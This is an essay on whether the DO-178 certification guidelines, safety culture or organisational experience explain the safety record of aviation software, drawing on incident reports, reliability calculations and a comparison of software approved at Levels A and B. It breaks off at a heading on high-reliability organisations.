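# Safety culture and organisational experience as causes of software safety

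## How safety-critical software is approved, and what the standards leave out

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. It runs in nuclear protection systems, in medical devices and in airliners, where computers handle flight control, the autopilot, fuel management and navigation. Before a new type of airliner may carry passengers, a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in Europe must accept evidence that the aircraft is safe enough. Most of the evidence for the software follows a single set of guidelines, DO-178. Consortia of manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties wrote the first version in 1982 and revised it in 1985. DO-178B followed in 1992, and DO-178C, which mostly adds supplements to DO-178B, followed in 2012.

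The approach seems to work, but nobody knows exactly how well or why. Rushby (2011) came to that conclusion in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, after observing that investigators had attributed no crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, called much the same record "comforting and surprising". More than 22,000 certified jets were in service by then, but 22 years after the guidelines came out, there were still no public data on how many defects they prevent. Daniels, who works for a company that verifies avionics software, noted that people who want to cut costs argue that some of the required work is unnecessary. He worried that if nobody knows why the guidelines succeed, a company could drop the part that matters. Both papers predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

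Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, thought the guidelines probably work because their content is sound and people carry them out diligently. He also thought that "factors outside the standards relating to safety culture, experience, and conservatism" might contribute. If those factors account for much of the industry's safety record, a younger industry, such as the companies that train general-purpose AI models, could adopt the guidelines word for word and still not match that record.

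### From the aircraft down to the code

Regulators approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. They have learned from experience that many dangers come from unforeseen interactions between seemingly separate systems, often when something else has already failed. When a manufacturer applies for approval of a new type, the FAA decides which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer proposes how to show that the design meets them.

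Engineers then consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed. A function can stop, work incorrectly, or activate when it shouldn't, and the last two are often worse than the first. Fixing one hazard can also add others. For example, an automatic system that detects and smothers fires in the cargo hold reduces the fire hazard, but the engineers then have to examine how reliable the system is and what new hazards it introduces. They grade every failure condition on a five-level scale, from "catastrophic" (the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing) to "no effect". The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. Where the analysis finds a problem, they change the design, for example by adding a backup, and then repeat the analysis for systems and subsystems.

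Safety analysis stops at the lowest-level components, including software, whose internals are not analysed for safety. Engineers write requirements that state what each component must do, then demand a correct implementation. Daniels describes the goal of DO-178B as software that correctly implements the system requirements allocated to it.

Software can be correct without being safe. A fuel management program is correct if it pumps fuel between the tanks exactly as its requirements specify, and safe if the aircraft stays in balance and the engines keep getting fuel. If the requirements overlook some combination of tank levels and failed pumps, a correct program can starve an engine. This would be a requirements error, a fault in the specified behaviour rather than in the code. The guidelines do provide one link back to the safety analysis. When programmers add a requirement that doesn't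 trace to a higher-level requirement, someone has to consider its effect on the safety of the whole system.

How much evidence of correctness a company has to produce depends on the software's assurance level, which follows from the worst thing its failure could do. In Rushby's account the levels, the tolerable failure rates and the number of objectives (pieces of work that the company must show it has done) line up like this:

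| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | DO-178B objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous or severe-major | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |
| E | No effect | – | none |

The objectives require the company to write plans, hold reviews, run tests, strictly control versions, and trace each requirement to the code and the tests. People independent of the development team must do some of this work. The company decides how to do it all, and may propose a different method for meeting an objective if that method serves the same intent, but the guidelines seldom state the intent.

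One objective at Level A is to achieve "modified condition/decision coverage", which means that tests written from the requirements must together exercise the code's branching logic to a fairly demanding degree. Rushby finds two purposes for this besides thorough testing. First, it makes the company write detailed requirements, because tests written from the requirements can reach all the branches only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Second, it reveals "dead" code that no such test reaches, which experience has shown can sometimes run. A company that replaced these tests with an equally thorough method could lose these other two benefits without noticing.

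A safety case is an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Rushby suggests that the committees behind a standard in effect work out a general safety case for a whole class of systems as they argue about what evidence to demand. They publish the list of evidence but generally leave the argument unwritten.

### Designees

Checking that a company has met dozens of objectives takes a great deal of work. European agencies charge applicants a fee for it. The FAA charges nothing and relies instead on Designated Engineering Representatives, or designees, engineers it approves to check compliance on its behalf. The manufacturer or supplier usually employs them. They follow a software project from start to finish and hold formal reviews at set stages.

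When a designee is on the company's staff, the company appears to be checking its own work. Rushby reports the defence that such a designee may know the system far better than a visiting inspector, and that the arrangement puts more people on the job than the regulator could. This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that the designee has worked with the system for a long time and is willing to delay the employer's schedule. Following DO-178B does not produce that experience or that willingness. Rushby adds that where manufacturers have contracted software out to newer firms, the designees tend to be outside consultants, which weakens the argument that designees know the system well.

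### One catastrophe in a billion hours

The regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance explains as so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. The guidance gives a probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

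Rushby gives a derivation. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 ways of failing catastrophically, which makes 100 failure conditions. If each condition occurs at a rate *r* per hour, the whole fleet should expect this many catastrophes in its lifetime:

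100 × 10⁷ × *r* = 10⁹ × *r*

To keep that number to about one or less, *r* must be at most about 10⁻⁹. The same limit can be derived from accident history. The generation of aircraft before heavy use of software had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If that rate is divided equally among the same 100 failure conditions, each can contribute at most 10⁻⁹ per hour without making flying more dangerous.

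Neither route gives a precise figure. At exactly 10⁻⁹, the first predicts one catastrophe per fleet rather than none. Its assumptions are also out of date, because manufacturers now build some types by the thousand and airlines fly them more intensively and for longer. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft with the same hours per aircraft would need a rate fifty times lower. Regulators keep the number as an aid to judgement. A draft circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2022), presents its methods as a supplement to the "engineering and operational judgment" that any demonstration of compliance depends on. Since Rushby wrote, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) has amended the rule behind the circular to standardise how manufacturers assess systems, including flight controls and engines.

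A harder problem is how to connect the target to the software, because the target is a failure rate and the objectives produce evidence of correctness. The tolerable rate falls by a factor of ten thousand from Level C to Level A, while the number of objectives rises from 57 to 66. It is unclear why nine more objectives should make a program ten thousand times less likely to fail in a given hour.

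Rushby calls this a conundrum and says it has had little attention. The best answer he knows comes from Bertolino and Strigini and from Littlewood, researchers who proposed thinking about whether software is perfect, in the sense that it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. Perfection in this sense means doing what the requirements *should have* asked for, so it is a stronger claim than correctness. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but more evidence can justify more confidence. In the simple case of a system that has to respond to separate demands, such as an emergency shutdown, it follows that

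P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect)

because perfect software contributes nothing to the total. Nuclear regulators in effect set the first factor to 1: they assume that the software has faults and ask for extensive random testing to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Aircraft regulators set the second factor to 1, so everything depends on the first. Meeting the objectives at Level A would then have to justify a doubt of about one in a billion that the software is perfect. Rushby does not believe that the objectives can justify that much on their own.

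### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture is one candidate for the missing part. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Others used it without agreeing on its meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that questions of nuclear plant safety get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

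The group wanted to describe what written procedures miss. It argued that good practices are essential but not enough if people apply them mechanically, and said this applies to software development, among other kinds of work. Suppose an engineer has to review the requirements for a flight control program. She can confirm that every box on the checklist is ticked and sign, or she can stop and ask what the program will do if two sensors disagree. If her question turns up nothing, the signature in the file will be the same either way, and an auditor will find the objective met.

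Britain's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (ACSNI) produced the other standard definition in 1993. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, reproduces it in *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*. It defines an organisation's safety culture as the product of individual and group values, attitudes, perceptions, competencies and habits of behaviour. These determine how committed the organisation is to managing health and safety, and how well it does so.

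"Competencies" is an awkward item in that list because, if culture includes what people know how to do, every benefit of long experience also counts as a benefit of culture, and no evidence could separate the two. It is more useful to define safety culture narrowly, as the shared values, habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety takes time or money. This is close to the current definition used by Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, whose *Safety Culture* describes the result of a safety culture as "behavioural norms that consistently emphasise safety over competing goals".

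Safety climate is what staff say about safety in their organisation at one moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. The idea is older than safety culture. Key, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, trace it to the psychologist Dov Zohar, who in 1980 asked workers in 20 industrial organisations 40 questions and found that their answers correlated with ratings by experienced safety inspectors. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, but Key and colleagues repeat a comparison that separates them: culture resembles personality, and climate resembles mood. For example, a survey measures climate if it asks programmers this week whether their manager would let them delay a release to repeat a test, while culture is a matter of whether managers really do allow it, over many releases and with a customer waiting.

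### Organisational experience and tacit knowledge

Organisational experience is what an organisation has learned from building, operating and repairing earlier systems, kept in its people, routines and records. Rushby mentions an incident in which false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats on the front of the wings to retract during take-off. A company that had experienced this would probably check, on its next aircraft, which other systems use the thrust reverser's signals. If it added the check to its standard tests, engineers who had never heard of the incident would also benefit.

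Some of what people learn is tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that we know more than we can tell. For example, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few can explain how. An engineer who has worked on one autopilot for fifteen years may feel uneasy about a small change to its timing before she can explain why, and so examine it more closely. Rushby fears that an outside designee may lack this kind of knowledge.

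An organisation can have a commitment to safety, relevant experience or good records without having the others. Engineers at a new company may be willing to delay any release for a hazard they recognise, yet miss one that nobody there has met before. An old manufacturer may know which sensor failures matter but, close to a deadline, ship without checking for them. Records can also remain after the people who could interpret them have left. A wave of retirements removes experience at once but may leave attitudes unchanged, while new owners or a new bonus scheme can change attitudes even if all the engineers stay.

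Rushby points out that few companies develop aircraft systems, and that most of them have long experience, have a safety culture and follow the same guidelines. A good safety record across these companies therefore cannot by itself show which of the three factors is responsible.

That leaves four answers to the question Rushby and Daniels raised. One is that the standards made the software safe, because their content is sound and companies follow them. Another is that safety culture made it safe, because people who care about safety do the work behind the paperwork properly. A third is long experience with designs that change slowly, so that the lessons of one generation of aircraft still apply to the next. The fourth, sceptical answer is that "culture" is a name people give to other causes after the event.

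## The case for written standards, and how far the aircraft record supports it

The simplest explanation of the record is that the guidelines work as their writers intended. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, state this without reservation. They propose a statistical method of certifying AI systems and hold up aviation as the model. In their view DO-178 "has achieved an extraordinary safety record" because it makes developers demonstrate that a system will perform its intended function, and no recorded commercial crash has come from a failure in software certified under it. (Whether the 737 MAX crashes change that depends on whether software that follows a bad requirement has failed.)

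There is a good case for this view. Investigators look into every airliner accident and incident, and their findings feed into later versions of the guidelines. A company that has never had a particular failure can therefore benefit from the experience of one that has, just by meeting the objectives. Manufacturers, suppliers and regulators all sit on the committees that write the guidelines, and the meetings are legally required to be public, so a single company's blind spots are unlikely to shape the result.

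A standard also sets a minimum for every company that follows it. The main alternative is to let each company write its own safety case, which can fit a particular system better but leaves more room for self-deception. After a British military Nimrod crashed in 2006, an independent review found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. Rushby cites that review as a reason for caution, and suggests that the community and skills that develop around a shared standard may support a company better than a safety case written alone. A standard's list of objectives has to suit every system it covers, which is possible for airliners because they are so similar, but medical devices may vary too much.

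Designees also check the work as each project proceeds. Boeing and Airbus have traditionally worked closely with their system suppliers, which makes it less likely that each company will leave a hazard for the other to deal with.

Even a standard with a mediocre list of objectives might make software safer. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, reports on a 2014 workshop about how to find out whether software safety standards work. They point out that a standard can keep out incompetent companies, which cannot complete the process. It also gives certifiers leverage, because an official who doubts a design can withhold approval until the company improves it. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If they are right, standards matter most for weaker companies.

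### One testing rule with three uses

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, shows how much a single objective can do. Take an invented landing warning, which should sound if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and either the landing gear is up or the flaps are not set. These three conditions have eight possible combinations. MC/DC requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough:

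| Test | Below 1,000 feet | Gear up | Flaps not set | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | sounds |
| 2 | no | yes | no | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | no | silent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, tests 1 and 3 only in the gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. Under a weaker rule requiring only that the warning sound once and stay silent once, a company could stop after tests 1 and 2. A program that ignored the flaps would pass both of those tests but fail test 4.

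If the requirement reads "warn the crew when the aircraft is not ready to land", nobody can derive test 4 from it. Someone has to write down that the flaps matter, and while doing so may notice that nobody has decided what should happen when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. If a programmer has also left in a branch that silences the warning during maintenance, none of the four tests will reach it, and the coverage measurement will show the gap.

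In his slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby reports the opinion that the real benefit of MC/DC is the detailed requirements. He also describes a way to satisfy the objective but lose most of its value. Some autopilots work in pairs. The active one follows complex rules about when to enter "roll mode", while the standby one follows its partner. A tool that generates tests automatically will usually find the shortest test that reaches a given piece of code. To test the entry to roll mode, it puts the autopilot in standby and then tells it to go to roll mode, which doesn't exercise the complex rules. A company could achieve full MC/DC with such tests and find very few errors.

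MC/DC is good evidence that the guidelines contain sound engineering. It is also evidence that they rely on something unwritten, because MC/DC is only effective if the people who write the tests want to know whether the autopilot works.

### What years without a crash can show

How much confidence should a clean record give? Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

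P(no failure in *T* hours) = e^(−λ*T*)

If it does run for *T* hours without failing, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The limit lies where e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, which gives

λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

A program therefore needs about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The fleet in Rushby's derivation of the target flies only 10⁷ hours in its lifetime. Even if its software never failed in that time, the record would support a rate of only 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times the target.

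Across the industry as a whole, if each of the 22,000 jets that Daniels mentions flew 3,000 hours a year, ten years without a software-caused crash would amount to 6.6 × 10⁸ flight hours. That supports an upper limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ such crashes per hour, well below the rate of 10⁻⁷ or so for serious accidents from system failures in the previous generation of aircraft. The calculation is rough, but I see no reading of the record in which software looks like a common cause of crashes.

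But that average covers many different programs, and it counts crashes rather than failures. Nobody can use it to work out how reliable the next program will be or why the rate is low.

Testing before service cannot show that software meets the strictest reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that companies can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

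Testing can still take too long even if engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. A system that receives one input a day could in theory pass in 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second, but a digital flight control system receives about ten inputs every second.

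These calculations are generous because they assume a constant failure rate. Daniels adds that reliability models tend to treat failures as independent, whereas software defects cluster. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that only relatively modest claims about reliability are scientifically justified.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards committees are therefore unlikely to make quantification an objective, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

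Aircraft regulators set a 10⁻⁹ target for the failure probability of flight control, but they accept evidence that a program is correct instead of checking that it meets the target. Rushby sums up the attitude as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". This weakens Levy and Perl's analogy. They want regulators to set an acceptable failure probability for an AI system and check it by statistical sampling, and they treat the flight control target as proof that verifiable thresholds are possible for highly complex systems.

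### Failures that did not end in a crash

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when its display showed that it was approaching both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated speed fell from 270 knots to 158. The stall warning went off. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the automatic throttle then added power, and he had to pull the thrust levers back by hand. On the way down he tried the left autopilot and then the right one. Each time the aircraft banked and the nose dropped, so he flew back to Perth manually and landed safely.

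*In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2007) traced the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit contained six accelerometers and could tolerate the failure of some of them, which let airlines postpone repairs. Accelerometer 5 had failed in June 2001 in an unusual way that produced high false readings, and the software had excluded it. Restarting the aircraft's electrical system then reset the unit. When accelerometer 6 failed, four years after accelerometer 5, a software anomaly let accelerometer 5's readings back into the flight control calculations.

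The manufacturer searched its records and found four other units of this type in which two accelerometers had failed. None had produced false output, apparently because none of those accelerometers had failed with such high readings. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA told airlines to reinstall older software within weeks of the upset. But *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* reports that the anomaly had been in the unit's original software and that testing had not found it. Years of trouble-free flying had not exposed it either, because the program went wrong only after a particular series of hardware failures.

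Six months before the Perth upset, two engines shut down on an Airbus A340 near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. The crew discovered that they were critically low on fuel and landed at Amsterdam. Rushby explains that the aircraft had two fuel control computers, which compared their condition so that the healthier one could send out the commands. Both had faults, and the comparison picked the one that could not send anything. The backup systems stayed off because the two computers did not indicate that both had failed.

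In October 2008, one of the three motion-sensing units on a Qantas Airbus A330 began to put out false spikes of data, and two minutes later the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported in *In-flight upset* (2011) that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. Rushby counts this as the only accident, as distinct from an incident, in which software was involved.

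He concludes from the incident reports, and from what people in the industry have told him, that essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels, more cautiously, says this only of the majority of incidents. His example is a Lufthansa A320 that ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its computers blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust until the sensors registered that the aircraft was on the ground, which took several seconds on a wet runway in a crosswind. The software did what its requirements specified. Two people died and the aircraft burned, but the accident does not count against the software's safety record because investigators did not attribute it to software failure.

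DO-178B aims for a correct implementation, and if programming errors hardly ever cause incidents, companies that follow it seem to achieve one. But choosing the right requirements depends on the earlier safety analysis and on engineers who know what can go wrong, not on the guidelines. Rushby suspects that the weak point is the step where engineers turn requirements for a whole system into requirements for its software. DO-178B requires evidence that the two agree, but both can still be wrong, for example if nobody had thought about what the fuel computers should do when the healthier-looking one cannot transmit.

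Companies don't publish their internal defect data, so all of this evidence comes from failures serious enough to produce a public report. Programming errors may be common but caught by other safeguards.

Pilots are one such safeguard. Daniels worries that the industry has relied on automation less than it supposed. He cites the Perth upset, in which the software failed and the captain switched off the autopilot and flew back. He sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to do this, and mentions Colgan Air Flight 3407 and Air France Flight 447, which both crashed in 2009 after their crews lost control. If pilots have been making up for software failures, counting crashes makes the software look more reliable than it is, and the record could get worse if their skills decline, even if the software stays the same.

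The aircraft's design also helped the pilots at Perth. The 777's primary flight computer compared the faulty readings with those of a separate backup unit, which made the first pitch-up less severe. The designers had assumed that a unit might fail and had limited the damage it could do. A good part of the aircraft safety record may be due to this kind of whole-aircraft engineering, which DO-178B does not cover.

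### How much Level A adds

Rushby used such incidents to estimate what the guidelines contribute. He returned to his inequality, P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect), but dropped the aircraft regulators' assumption that the second factor is 1. The programs in the incidents had run for far less than 10⁹ hours when they failed, so he guessed that recent aircraft software fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse.

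He then allowed for testing. Manufacturers test the complete aircraft and its systems massively, and they take no credit for this under DO-178B. He thought it plausible that such testing alone shows that even imperfect software fails with a probability below 10⁻³. By the 3/*T* rule this would take only about 3,000 failure-free hours, so it is a believable figure. Dividing one guess by the other gives

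P(imperfect) ≈ 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

On these numbers, approval at Level A leaves a doubt of about one in ten thousand, which is 100,000 times what the target would allow if testing were given no weight. Testing outside the guidelines provides the other factor of a thousand.

Rushby admits that he is "cutting a lot of corners". The inequality is about separate demands, but he puts failures per hour into it. This treats each hour of flight as a fresh demand, although flight software runs continuously and an error in one hour can corrupt what it does in the next. A full treatment would have to deal with rates properly, distinguish chance in the world from gaps in our knowledge, and show that beliefs about the two factors on the right-hand side of the inequality can be kept separate. They may not be separable, because a careless team might leave more faults in its program and also faults that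 show up more often.

Rushby's estimate that the probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴ also looks optimistic. If software fails at 10⁻⁷ and testing keeps the second factor at or below 10⁻³, the probability of imperfection must be at least 10⁻⁴, and it may be much higher. If only one Level A program in ten thousand had a dangerous fault, investigators should not have found several of them already, unless the industry had approved tens of thousands of such programs or the faulty ones were approved at lower levels.

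The calculation also can't separate the effect of DO-178B's text from that of the companies that follow it. It removes the effect of system testing, so the 10⁻⁴ still reflects everything else, including any effect of culture or experience on how well people did the work.

### Level A against Level B

A more direct test is to compare software approved at different levels. If the objectives prevent faults, programs that had to meet more objectives should contain fewer faults. Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, reported such a comparison in the journal CrossTalk (2003). His group advised Britain's Ministry of Defence on the safety of software in large military aircraft. The group used static analysis, examining the code without running it to establish what it will do under any conditions. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines, and the systems they controlled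 included engines, fuel, brakes and flight.

German found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B software. The article combines results from various systems and names the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport, only in a reference, although Daniels describes the article as a study of that aircraft's software.

German's comparison doesn't show that the guidelines are ineffective, because the Level A and Level B programs had been through nearly the same process. Level A has only one more objective than Level B, MC/DC, though it also requires more of the checking to be independent. Timothy Budden, writing in the same issue of CrossTalk, lists 20 kinds of document and record that a company needs for approval. Levels A and B both require all of them, and Level A demands more rigour or independence for only two, the test procedures and the test results. A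 comparison with Level D, which has less than half as many objectives, or with software written under no guidelines, would be much more informative.

The measure is also crude. Only about 1% of the anomalies had any implications for safety, so two programs with the same number of anomalies could differ a lot in how dangerous they were. German gives no figures for the comparison between levels. He concludes that static analysis finds problems that even the most extensive testing misses, so companies should do both.

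He also reports "surprising amounts of dead code" at both levels, which is less favourable to the guidelines because MC/DC testing is supposed to reveal dead code at Level A. Companies may have deliberately left some of this code in and switched it off, which DO-178B permits. For the rest, either the tests missed it or people saw the gaps in coverage and accepted them.

The difference between programming languages was much larger. Programs in C had an anomaly every 6 to 38 lines on average, while those in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that is easier to analyse, had one every 250 lines. DO-178B leaves the choice of language to the company. The cause is again uncertain, because a company that accepts SPARK's restrictions may be more careful in other ways.

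### Experiments on the standard itself

Graydon and Holloway make the same objection to the aircraft record, that careful developers might both follow the guidelines and write safe software. Nobody has measured how closely following the guidelines correlates with software safety. Companies have used several versions of DO-178, and there are stories of lenient assessors, so "followed the standard" may mean different things on different projects.

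Daniels would have liked to compare the service history of software approved at each level, but he doubted that companies would release the data, or even that it existed. He instead proposed an experiment on existing open-source software, such as the testing tool CUnit or the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify the software to Level D, while another would verify it to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and then Level A. At each stage the researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent.

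This would be a considerable improvement on what exists. The team that worked up from Level C would show directly how many more defects the additional objectives uncover in the same program. The comparison between Levels C and D would be less reliable, since one team might be better than the other. Ruling that out would require several teams at each level. The experiment would also provide little evidence about bad requirements, which cause most of the known incidents, because neither CUnit nor OpenSSL is part of an aircraft with hazards to analyse.

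Daniels proposed this but had no results to report. Graydon and Holloway were also planning research, and much of their paper is about what makes it hard. Students are easy to recruit but may not work like professional engineers, and professionals have little time to spare. Companies fear that competitors or lawyers will use their defect records. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary collect the records, remove the names and pass them on, and that employers lend engineers to experiments much as they already let them review technical papers.

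Researchers also have to decide whether to test the text of a standard, the way companies apply it, or a particular "recipe", meaning one set of techniques that satisfies it. A laboratory experiment on a recipe can show that a technique finds defects, but it may miss the effect of knowing that an outside certifier will look at the work. A study of real projects would include that effect, mixed with the effects of everything else about the companies. To separate the effect of the standard from those of safety culture and experience, researchers would need to see very different organisations apply the same objectives. One version of Daniels's experiment would compare teams from an established avionics supplier with teams from a competent software company that has never worked on aircraft. If both found the same defects at Level A, the written objectives would be the main reason.

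## The case for safety culture

An established avionics supplier might find more defects than a newcomer working to the same objectives because its people take those objectives more seriously. Rushby raised this possibility in his 2007 slides, which also mention the Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel and the Boeing 777 upset near Perth. He suggested that current development and certification practices "may be insufficient in the absence of safety culture".

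Rushby called safety culture implicit knowledge, and objected that a certification regime should be effective because of its explicit requirements. An official can check whether a company has met a written objective, but not whether it has knowledge that nobody wrote down. A company can also lose that knowledge without breaking a rule, and Rushby thought this was already happening, partly because of outsourcing.

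In his 2011 paper, Rushby called some of the flaws in the incident reports "egregious" and wondered how they could have passed DO-178B. If software like that can pass, approval may not be a strong guarantee, and something else may explain part of the good record. He listed the safety culture of the companies and the oversight of the manufacturers that put the systems together among the possible explanations. He expected companies with a history of safety to adopt a standard's practices fully, while others might meet only its literal requirements. A company that did the minimum could test its autopilot only in standby mode and stop testing once it reached full coverage.

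This argument shows at most that something outside DO-178B helps, which could equally be pilots, backup systems or whole-aircraft testing. Calling culture "implicit knowledge" also makes it hard to distinguish from experience. To treat culture as a separate explanation, its defenders need to say what people do differently because of it.

### How culture could change code

Requirements are the most plausible place to look. Rushby blames them for essentially all failures of flight software, and the pattern seems to hold elsewhere. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) write that most computer-related accidents have involved errors in requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions, rather than coding errors. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) quotes a later book by Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who says the same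 of nearly all serious accidents involving software over twenty years.

Checklists don't reliably detect requirements errors, because most of their items compare one document with another. If the requirements leave out a condition, the programmer and the tester leave it out too, and even full MC/DC won't reveal a branch that nobody wrote. Someone has to notice the omission and act on it.

The A340's fuel computers had a gap of this kind. Suppose four people at an imaginary supplier have a chance to catch such an omission.

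A programmer sees that the rule for choosing the healthier computer doesn't check whether that computer can transmit. She can code the rule as written, which will pass every test, or she can question it. The person who wrote it may work for another company, and an answer may take a week. Her colleagues at some companies would expect her to ask, while at others her manager would tell her to stick to the contract. She is also more likely to ask if the aircraft manufacturer works closely with the supplier, because she will know whom to call.

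A tester sees the output disappear for a moment while both computers have faults. The test procedure doesn't mention this, so formally the test has passed. He can blame the test equipment, run the test again and file the cleaner result, or he can report something he doesn't understand and may not be able to reproduce.

If an engineer reports a doubt about a software requirement, a reviewer may read the report only two days before delivery. DO-178B may require the reviewer to be independent of the development team, but it doesn't determine what her employer will think of her if she holds up the delivery. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that defences tend to degenerate when pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates. If the reviewer learns that she needs proof of danger to justify a delay, she will approve the software despite most doubts about its requirements, because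 such doubts rarely come with proof.

Finally, once the aircraft is in service, an airline mechanic finds that a fuel computer produced no output for a few seconds before a backup took over. A report of this near-miss could lead to a corrected requirement for the whole fleet, but only if it reaches the people who wrote the requirement. Dobbe notes that people avoid using reporting systems that are confusing, lead to no follow-up, or might expose them or a colleague to punishment.

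An airline incident shows the value of passing on odd observations. AeroSafety World's *High Culture In Airline Aviation* (2007), written by a former head of safety at two major airlines, describes a passenger who noticed before take-off that the spoilers on the wings were fully extended. The cabin crew told the pilots, though they could easily have assumed that the pilots knew. A cable connection had failed in a way that bypassed the take-off warning system, and without the crew's report the pilots would probably have tried to take off.

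In all these situations, the person who speaks up immediately faces delay or embarrassment. The benefit is avoiding an accident, perhaps years later, and nobody will thank her for it. A safety culture changes this by leading people to expect their colleagues' support when they speak up, even if they turn out to be wrong.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that *k* people each have one chance to catch an omission before release. Each notices it with probability *n* and, having noticed, speaks up with probability *r*. If they act independently, and speaking up always leads to a correction, then

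P(omission survives) = (1 − *nr*)^*k*

With four people and some invented numbers, this gives:

| Company | Notices (*n*) | Speaks up (*r*) | Omission survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, open | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Experienced, silent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 66% |
| Inexperienced, open | 0.1 | 0.9 | 69% |

All three companies could produce the same signed records. Culture mainly affects *r* and experience mainly affects *n*. Because the two are multiplied, a company that is bad at one loses most of the benefit of the other. The number of errors that reach service doesn't show whether *r* or *n* was low. Assuming independence also makes the silent company look better than it is, since a manager who humiliates one engineer in a meeting may silence the other three.

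A crash in Texas in 1991 suggests that inspectors can miss a weak safety culture. AeroSafety World recounts that mechanics had removed fasteners from the tail of a commuter aircraft and nobody replaced them before it returned to service. All 14 people on board died. FAA inspectors then examined the airline's maintenance programme, found very few deficiencies and complimented the airline on its internal evaluation. Several months later, another of its aircraft had to turn back, apparently because someone had removed bolts from a wing panel without replacing them. A member of the board that investigated the crash wanted the official cause to include management's failure to establish a culture that enforced approved procedures. But the case involves aircraft maintenance, not software, and a badly designed handover between shifts could also explain both mistakes.

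### High-reliability organisations

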